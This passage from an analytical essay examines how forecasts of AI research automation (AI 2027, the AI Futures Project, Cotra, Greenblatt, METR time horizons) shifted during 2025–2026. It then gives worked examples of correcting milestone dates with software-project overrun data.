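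Several newspapers made the 2025 slip look larger than it was. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had treated 2027 as the most likely single year, with somewhat later medians. The newspapers compared that most likely year with a median from the new model, and mistook results based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's own view.

The project's forecasts for narrower milestones show the same reversal:

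| Published | Milestone | Median dates | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, FutureSearch 2033 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | New model, with less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
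| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo end of 2028 | New methods, slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All forecasters 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The milestones differ in difficulty, so the table understates both movements. An automated coder is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, but Lifland's December date for an automated coder was later than the date he had previously given for a superhuman coder. By November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to achieve than either, about three years before the date he had once given for a superhuman coder.

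### Why the dates became later in 2025

With every input at its median, one version of the April 2025 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The December model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five-year difference down as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs, mainly time horizons | 1 year |
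| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from observing that AI had progressed more slowly than expected, and the rest came from rethinking the model. The last row resembles a task missing from a project plan, because in the old model labour was the only input to better software.

The first row looks different after November 2026, because METR's assessment suggests that AI was already speeding up research a great deal. The project had good reasons for the change, since the old model ignored that research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and it contained the programming error described earlier. But correcting a mistake can make a forecast worse if another mistake was offsetting it. The old model may have been closer to the truth about AI's help in 2026 partly by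 luck.

In 2025 there was also evidence of slow progress outside the models. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked AI 2027's predictions for that year and put the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario had described. The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, instead of June as predicted.

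### Why they became earlier in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. So about a third of the year-and-a-half revision to his forecast seems to come from changing his mind about what an automated coder needs.

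The AI Futures Project's August update relied more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, the forecaster assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which points to about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would have brought the date forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer time partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

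Lifland also moved his date later than the model's again to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than before. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasters for this update, lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, partly for the same reason. Three months later, all of these adjustments seemed to have gone in the wrong direction. Allowing for unknown problems had helped Lifland in 2025, when errors in the model made its dates too early, but it did not protect him from errors that made them too late.

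The August update also estimated that actual progress was running at 70 to 90% of the AI 2027 pace. Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, because he had not calculated the results before choosing the inputs. But all three methods used the same model of how automation speeds up research, so their agreement did not show that this model was right, and the November evidence called it into question.

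### The inference that AI had raised the pace 1.7 times

Using the calculation described above, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 was less than 4%.

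They calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that AI's contribution to software research was behind the scenario. Much of this reversal could come from better information about Anthropic rather than a sudden change in the company's research.

How much a forecaster should update on an unlikely result depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose AI has multiplied the pace by either 1.2 or 1.7, and a model gives the higher figure a 4% chance. If evidence like METR's is ten times as likely when the higher figure is true, that figure's probability rises to 29%; if the evidence is fifty times as likely, it rises to 68%. If the total pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be much less than 1.7. A forecaster who was very confident in the August model should therefore have remained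 doubtful of the higher figure. Lifland's group instead concluded that the model was probably wrong, though they could not establish why.

They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
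| Extending the growth of uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from unlikely simulations in a model that its makers no longer trust. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations would reach a pace of 1.7 by November, and the runs that did may have done so for reasons that don't apply to the real world. When the group also required a pace of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because reaching 1.7 by November then took less growth than it had in most of the original matching runs.

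Most of the methods also rely on the same evidence, either Anthropic's own data or METR's analysis of it, so an error in that evidence would affect several rows at once. The agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker support than five independent studies would be.

According to Mowshowitz, the result should have been less surprising, because a report released with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. In his view, forecasters who revised their forecasts substantially in November had given too little weight to what the labs were saying.

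### Forecasts with known outcomes

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores survey predictions from 421 people about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The table's last column shows the actual gain divided by the gain in the median forecast. A value above 1 means forecasters underestimated the gain.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Actual gain / forecast gain |
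|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

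The forecasters were about right on two benchmarks, too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. Their largest error in the table was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

The forecasters erred in the other direction on public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when the actual share was about 0.6%.

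The participants were not a typical group. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If they were prone to hype, they should have expected too much from 2025, but on most of these quantities they did not. However, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accurate forecasts for 2025 don't show whose date for automated research is right.

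Other scorecards contain more forecasts that proved too optimistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast that AI could do the work of a researcher or engineer by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* left that forecast open in mid-2026 because nobody had yet demonstrated autonomous research from start to finish. It also found AI revenue well behind the essay's forecast of about $100 billion a year. The survey's participants, by contrast, had expected too little revenue for 2025, so whether a forecast ran early or late can depend on who made it.

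The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These grades are useful for checking accuracy but poor for checking whether the predictions expected progress too early or too late. Most errors in a list of events predicted for the next year will be events that did not happen, and the list omits advances that nobody predicted.

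Experts' forecasts have shifted towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 69-year gap between the later survey's dates for two rather similar milestones suggests that many respondents had not thought much about either. Rewording the question can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Experts did change their minds, but the shift gives little reason to trust the new dates.

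### Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 participants in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best system measured at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that figure because growth had recently been faster.

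In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The forecast for the year was growth from 5 hours to 24, or 2.3 doublings. Growth from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.3 doublings, so more than half of the forecast growth had appeared within weeks. On March 5 Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

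The evidence for this revision was better than one noisy measurement. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The original forecast may never be scored precisely, because METR's task set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, erred in both directions. At the start of 2025 he thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that this had not happened. He lowered his estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033.

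He now expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. Doubling at that rate from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would give a little under five hours by early February 2026. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at more than twice that. The eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025 arrived about half a year late, but his revised trend almost immediately proved too slow.

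In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations by a wide margin. He also underestimated how much research would speed up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Greenblatt's August revision was a reasonable response to half a year of disappointing results, but it shows that a few months of data are weak evidence of a trend. A project manager who adds time after every delay and removes it after every good week will also keep changing the completion date. Widening the forecast range in both directions would have been safer.

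### When AI does work that people have estimated

An accurate estimate of how long a job would take people can still be a bad forecast of when it will finish if AI ends up doing the work. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a project to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He had five years of funding and aimed in that time only to reduce the theorem to results already known in the 1980s. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of AI agents working under one researcher had written in 11 days.

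Five years is about 165 times as long as 11 days, but each agent did not necessarily work 165 times as fast as a mathematician. If 50 agents ran day and night, they would have worked 13,200 hours in 11 days, or more than six working years at 2,000 hours each. Even at human speed, they could do a great deal in that time if the work divided well. They could also use proofs that people had already written for the same checking software.

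The five-year plan may have been realistic for the people it described. Like nearly every software estimate, it assumed a fixed group of workers whose speed would not change much. The usual correction for overruns keeps that assumption and adds time, which would have made this forecast worse.

Cotra's other examples include a web browser, a C compiler and the port of a large game, each of which would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Cotra suggests that a project lasting many months may consist largely of tasks lasting a few weeks, which a company could give to separate agents. The time a large project takes people would then be a poor guide to its difficulty. Cotra doubts that this division would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project.

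The results in these examples are easy to check, unlike those of much research. A proof checker rejects a faulty step immediately, and a compiler can be run against thousands of tests. Greenblatt limits his claim to software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Even for those tasks, he expects the time horizon at 90% success to be closer to hours or days than to months. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failed attempts, so we can't use a list of spectacular results to work out how often AI finishes a job ahead of the human estimate.

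An ordinary overrun also causes less delay when the pace of work is increasing. Suppose a milestone needs 40 months of progress at today's pace, and the pace doubles smoothly every year. The milestone will arrive in about 21 months. If it turns out to need a third more work, or 53 months of progress at today's pace, it will arrive in about 24 months. The wait grows by only 17% because the extra work comes at the end, when progress is fastest. If the pace stops increasing, this reduction in delay disappears.

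### What the sceptics can still say

In April 2025, FutureSearch gave the latest median date for a superhuman coder, 2033. Its post *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* argues that even a well-defined job, such as making one piece of code run faster, requires agents to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. The post also argues that forecasters who use a model struggle to consider every factor outside it. Nobody had demonstrated the full automation of AI research by November 2026, so the events of that year have not refuted FutureSearch's case.

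At least one careful model pointed to a date later than 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It appeared in February, before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, so its date may be too late. But it was forecasting almost complete automation, and no observation has ruled out 2032.

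The evidence that led forecasters to change so many dates in November is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work. Lifland and colleagues published their revision within a week of METR's assessment and warned that the modelling might contain errors, as their first model had.

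The group also wants AI companies to pause or slow down, and an early date supports that argument. The suspicion that this influenced the forecast is not very convincing, because the same people published later dates throughout 2025, even though those dates weakened the case for urgency.

Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow AI development in 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives late, that would not show that the forecast was wrong. Without such a slowdown, the forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. A miss would be only moderate evidence of bias, because something "likely" may still not happen, but the evidence would come from an actual outcome rather than another revised forecast.

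## Correcting a forecast, with worked examples

AI forecasts have recently erred in both directions, so adding a third to every forecast's timeline would improve some and make others worse. A correction from the software record helps only if the causes that made software projects late also affect the forecast. A reader who starts by adding a percentage may also be correcting a date that already includes an allowance for delay, or one that was never a median.

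### The procedure

1. Fix what counts as done. Write down what the AI must do, how often it must succeed, at what cost, and who will judge.
2. Identify the kind of forecast. It may be a target date, a sum of steps or an extended trend, and the date itself may be a hope, a most likely year or a median.
3. List the allowances the forecaster has already made for delays, missing steps and faster research.
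4. Apply only the corrections whose cause is present.
5. Widen the interval at both ends. Without a record of past errors, use at least half to double the time remaining.
6. State what would change the result.

A forecast that AI will soon "do a researcher's work" could be right or wrong depending on how the first step defines that work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Yet Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November results that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

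Steve Newman's post on Second Thoughts defines OpenAI's automated researcher fairly strictly. The AI would have to carry out larger research projects about as well as a human researcher, with some generality and at a nearly competitive cost. He would not count isolated successes, such as the improved methods for multiplying matrices that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found.

The third step is to check the forecast's assumptions. Lifland and Jurkovic already allow for unlisted gaps, for AI speeding up its own development, and for labs having better models than they have released. But they assume no pandemic, nuclear war, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption. A reader who wants a date that doesn't depend on those assumptions can add time for these risks.

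The kind of forecast then determines what to correct:

| Kind of forecast | Software problem that may be present | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | Optimism about one's own plan | The time remaining |
| Sum of steps | Steps missing from the list | The amount of work, before converting it to calendar time |
| Trend | A wrong idea of how big the required project is | The required level |

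In the examples below, every assumed number carries the label "illustrative".

### A target date

In October 2025 OpenAI announced its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. From the end of one month to the end of the other is 29 months. The corrected duration is

planned duration × (1 + overrun).

If the work overruns by the usual average of 30 to 40%, the 29 months become 37.7 to 40.6 months, and the date moves to between December 2028 and March 2029.

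This is probably too large a correction for an even-odds date. The 30 to 40% is a mean, and it measures effort, whereas a company can put more people or computing power on a late project. The schedule figures from the software record give earlier dates for an ordinary delay, and a later one for a serious delay:

| Overrun applied to 29 months | Duration in months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, ordinary delay (low) | 31.9 | June 2028 |
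| 25%, ordinary delay (high) | 36.3 | November 2028 |
| 30%, mean effort overrun (low) | 37.7 | December 2028 |
| 40%, mean effort overrun (high) | 40.6 | March 2029 |
| 70%, serious delay | 49.3 | December 2029 |

OpenAI says it reached the "research intern" goal on time in September 2026, which leaves 18 months of the plan. If those months overrun by 30 to 40%, the automated researcher would arrive between September and November 2028. With an ordinary delay of 10 to 25%, it would arrive between late May and mid-August of that year.

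That calculation accepts OpenAI's definition of an intern. Suppose, for illustration, that a stricter judge thinks a real intern won't exist until March 2027. The first stage will then have taken 17 months instead of 11. If the second stage slips in the same proportion, it will take 28 months instead of 18, and the automated researcher will arrive in July 2029. The stricter definition delays the forecast date by about a year, which is more than the difference between assuming a 10% and a 40% overrun.

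Nobody outside OpenAI knows how likely the company thought it was to meet the date. As an illustration, if OpenAI privately gave it a 25% chance, and its uncertainty followed a lognormal curve whose 80% interval runs from half to double the median, its median would be April 2029, 42 months after the announcement. If it gave the date a 40% chance, the median would be August 2028. Adding a software overrun to either median would be right only if OpenAI's private odds were also too optimistic.

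The interval starts from an illustrative central date of September 2028, which is 21 months after December 2026. Halving and doubling those 21 months gives a range of 10.5 to 42 months, or October 2027 to June 2030. The early end falls before OpenAI's target, which is reasonable because Lifland and colleagues expect an AI of at least this ability in 2027.

The corrected forecast should change if OpenAI weakens its definition again, because the company may then meet the target on time without having built what it first described. It should also change if someone publishes a success rate on whole research projects done without human help, which would be much better evidence about the original goal than any overrun from the software record.

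### A sum of steps

Lifland names six gaps between an AI that has mastered a set of research-engineering tests and a superhuman coder. Together they add up to 37 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If steps missing from this list would add an illustrative 35% to the work, the total would rise by 13 months to 50.

These are months of work at the old pace. To turn them into calendar time, divide the path into stages and add up

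work in each stage / pace during that stage.

If the pace changes continuously, the sum becomes the integral of 1 / pace over the work. At a constant pace, the calculation is a single division:

| Pace relative to 2024 | Listed work (37 months) | With missing work (50 months) | Added delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 50 | 13 |
| 1.4 | 26.4 | 35.7 | 9.3 |
| 1.7 | 21.8 | 29.4 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 3.2 |

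The 1.7 is the speedup that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when the pace was close enough to that of 2024 for this purpose. METR's main estimate of the total pace, which includes causes other than AI, was 1.9, and at that rate the missing work takes 6.8 months. The 4 is an illustrative value between today's pace and the 8.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic use, in their own example, for the pace once a superhuman coder exists.

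The pace would probably change along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 12 months of work go at 1.7 times the old pace, the next 12 at 2.5 times and the last 13 at 4 times. The listed work then takes 7.1 + 4.8 + 3.3 months, or about 15. If the missing work comes at the end, it adds 3.2 months. If it has to be done first, before research speeds up further, it adds 7.6 months. A critic who thinks a step is missing should therefore say where in the sequence it belongs.

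The missing work can't be compressed if AI can't speed it up. If the forecaster forgot 13 months of waiting for a new data centre or running safety tests of a fixed length, that work still takes 13 calendar months, however fast the rest goes. For illustration, if only 5 of the 13 months are waiting and the other 8 go at 4 times the old pace, the added delay is 5 + 2, or 7 months. An average pace can hide such differences between tasks. If AI speeds up coding a great deal but the choice of experiments hardly at all, a forgotten gap in research judgment takes much longer to close than the average implies.

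The pace may also stop rising. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) gives a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It may simply be the effect of reasoning training, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. OpenAI's benchmark scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. At the time nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed a similar jump only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best models overall are not improving four times as fast as they originally did.

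The public data behind this argument are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and two similar jumps can have different causes. But if the explanation is right, there is no reason to expect Anthropic's current pace, though still fast, to climb towards 4. It would also mean that a forecaster following the best model from any company should use a lower figure, perhaps the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers' models. At a constant 1.7, the 50 months of work take 29 calendar months, compared with 18 on the rising path described above with the missing work at the end. That difference is larger than the delay from the missing work on either path.

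The example has not yet applied the third step. Lifland already had a median allowance of 5.5 months for unlisted gaps, so a reader who thinks 13 months are missing should add only 7.5, which is 4.4 calendar months at 1.7 times the old pace. Lifland's figures are also medians, whereas 35% is close to the mean software overrun. The median effort overrun in the Norwegian survey was about 20%. Twenty percent of 37 months is 7.4 months, and subtracting the existing allowance reduces the correction from 13 months of work to 1.9, or about five weeks at the current pace.

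To turn the resulting duration into a date, a reader must first establish whether and when AI reached an average score of 1.5 on the tests, because Lifland's 37 months start at that point. The 37 months are also a sum of the medians for each gap, and the median of the total is nearer 45 months by the rough calculation given earlier. Correcting this adds about 8 months of work, more than the software overrun adds after the allowance.

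The interval runs from half to double the calendar time, so the 29 months estimated at a constant pace become a range of roughly 15 to 59 months. Better evidence on the pace, especially scores for models released in 2027, would change this result most.

### A trend

The third example starts from an AI that can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The months remaining are

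3.6 × log₂(required hours / 40).

A one-month project takes a person about 160 hours, which is four times the starting level of 40 hours. Reaching it takes two doublings, or 7.2 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Newman's threshold for automated software engineering is a project of 100 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200,000 hours, or 5,000 times the starting level. Reaching it takes 12.3 doublings, or 44 months.

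| Required project | Hours | Doublings | Months | Date, counting from November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for one month | 160 | 2.0 | 7.2 | June 2027 |
| Two researchers for three months | 1,000 | 4.6 | 16.7 | April 2028 |
| First version of Google Docs, one person-year | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20.3 | July 2028 |
| Three researchers for six months | 3,000 | 6.2 | 22.4 | October 2028 |
| Newman's 100 person-years | 200,000 | 12.3 | 44.2 | July 2030 |

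The two research projects mark the range that a reader of Newman's post thought AI could handle by 2028.

The first and last rows are 37 months apart, and a software correction is small by comparison. If the one-month project takes 35% longer than people think, it takes 216 hours, and AI reaches that level 1.6 months later. The delay is the same if the 100 person-years are really 135. Stretching the waiting time itself by 35% would be a mistake, but even that would add only 2.5 months to the first row and 15 to the last, still much less than the gap between them.

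Newman put this threshold in early 2035. He added that going from 50% success to full competence might take a few more years, which would put automated software engineering in the late 2030s. The new starting level removes about four of his roughly 16 doublings, and shortening each doubling from seven months to 3.6 months cuts the time for the rest by almost half.

Newman also called OpenAI's March 2028 target "unambiguously inconsistent with the observed trend". On the new figures, AI would have a horizon of about 900 hours at the end of that month, close to the work in a three-month project for two researchers. The target now looks early by Newman's standard and roughly on trend by his reader's.

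A forecaster should check the inputs before relying on these dates. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "can finish" tasks a working week long, taken here as 40 hours. That may not mean exactly 50% success. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the same article. Kinniment and colleagues published the underlying results on November 20, 2026, using a new set of tasks. The older figures on METR's time horizons page cannot replace those results because they are unreliable above 16 hours. METR also says that the page is not a complete record of the most capable models and that an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so the forecast's starting point may be a little behind what the labs have.

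As illustrations, a true starting level of 30 hours would move every date in the table 1.5 months later, and one of 60 hours would move them 2.1 months earlier. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, would move the dates just over four months in either direction.

An error in the doubling time shifts distant thresholds more than near ones. Newman's threshold arrives in November 2029 if the doubling time is 89 days, METR's earlier estimate, and in January 2034 if it is seven months, the long-run rate. The same change moves the one-month project only from May 2027 to January 2028.

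The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If we assume, for illustration, a success curve with a slope of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Requiring 80% success then adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months, to every row. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but it has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

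Starting from AI's performance on real work instead of test tasks changes the answer even more. Naam estimates that the best model of September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks, about 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore around 12 minutes. Reaching 160 hours takes about 9 months from 26.7 hours and 35 months from 12 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing the best model of any company with OpenAI's own. The 160 hours would also have to be hours of work by OpenAI's staff, who know their code and would need less time for the same project. But a forecaster who expects AI to take over work inside a lab can't assume that the longer horizon applies there.

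It is also unclear whether Newman's 100-person-year project should count as one task. METR counts a job as a single long task only if it can't easily be split, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. If a lab could divide Newman's project into month-long pieces and give each to an agent, the required horizon would be nearer 160 hours than 200,000. Newman argues that large projects don't divide that way. His threshold and the one-month threshold therefore rest on different assumptions about whether the work can be split, and a longer trend line can't settle which is right.

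Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with plots of how well the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI, particularly when a benchmark adds longer tasks. That is good advice here, because every row of the table after the first depends on extending the trend far beyond the tasks on which METR has timed people.

If the wait is between half and double the forecast, the one-month project falls between March 2027 and January 2028, and Newman's threshold between September 2028 and early 2034. Results on projects of several hundred hours would help narrow both ranges. If agents that succeed on month-long projects fail on most year-long ones, Newman's higher threshold becomes more plausible.

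### Common mistakes

It is easy to correct a forecast twice, because published dates often already include corrections. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, two years later than his gaps model gave, partly because he had allowed for problems outside the model. Stretching the time to mid-2030 by another 35% would give 2032. The same mistake can make a date too early. A doubling time of 3.6 months comes from recent models, so it already reflects whatever help AI gave to the people who built them. Dividing the 44 months to Newman's threshold by 1.7 would give 26 months and count that help twice.

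The AI 2027 model also includes a speedup. Jurkovic expected algorithms to progress 5 to 60% faster than in 2024 once AI mastered the research-engineering tests. Since he attributed half of all progress to algorithms, the overall pace would be about 1.03 to 1.3 times that of 2024. A reader who prefers 1.7 should substitute it for that figure in the model rather than divide the model's published dates by it.

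Applying a mean overrun to a median date gives a number with no clear meaning. The mean overrun suits someone who pays for every month of delay, such as a funder supporting a safety team until a milestone is reached. For a date with even odds on either side, the median overrun is the right correction, and the upper end of the interval should cover the long delays.

Another mistake is to shift the date without widening the range. Suppose a forecast gives 24 months, with an 80% interval of 12 to 48. Adding 35% to all three numbers gives 32 months and an interval of 16 to 65. The upper limit may now be about right, but it would be better to leave the lower limit at 12, because an average overrun is not evidence that early arrivals have become less likely.

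Even a careful forecaster can give a narrow range. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Those are 1.4 doublings apart, which is only about five months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Cotra expected the horizon to double 2.3 times. A range from half to twice that many doublings would have run from 11 to 115 hours, which includes both February's measurement of 12 hours and Cotra's revised guess in March of more than 100. If the working week in METR's November results means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the outcome so far is at the top of the original range and far below the revised guess, though METR used different tasks.

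A forecaster can also get almost any answer by choosing the reference class after seeing the date each one gives. For OpenAI's 29 months, McKinsey's average schedule overrun of 7% gives the end of May 2028. The 2022 dataset of IT projects gives March 2028 with its median cost overrun of zero and March 2030 with its mean of 80%. OpenAI's record since October 2025 consists of one goal, which it met on time by its own definition, and would justify no correction.

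The best protection is to write down the reference class, and whether the correction will use its mean or median, before calculating anything. The reasons for choosing a class should concern the work itself, such as whether a company does it in-house, how experimental it is, and how vague the plan was at the start. Repeating the calculation with a second class that a critic might have chosen also helps. Correcting OpenAI's target for the range of ordinary schedule delays moves it to between June and November 2028, and someone who publishes only one of those months should explain why.
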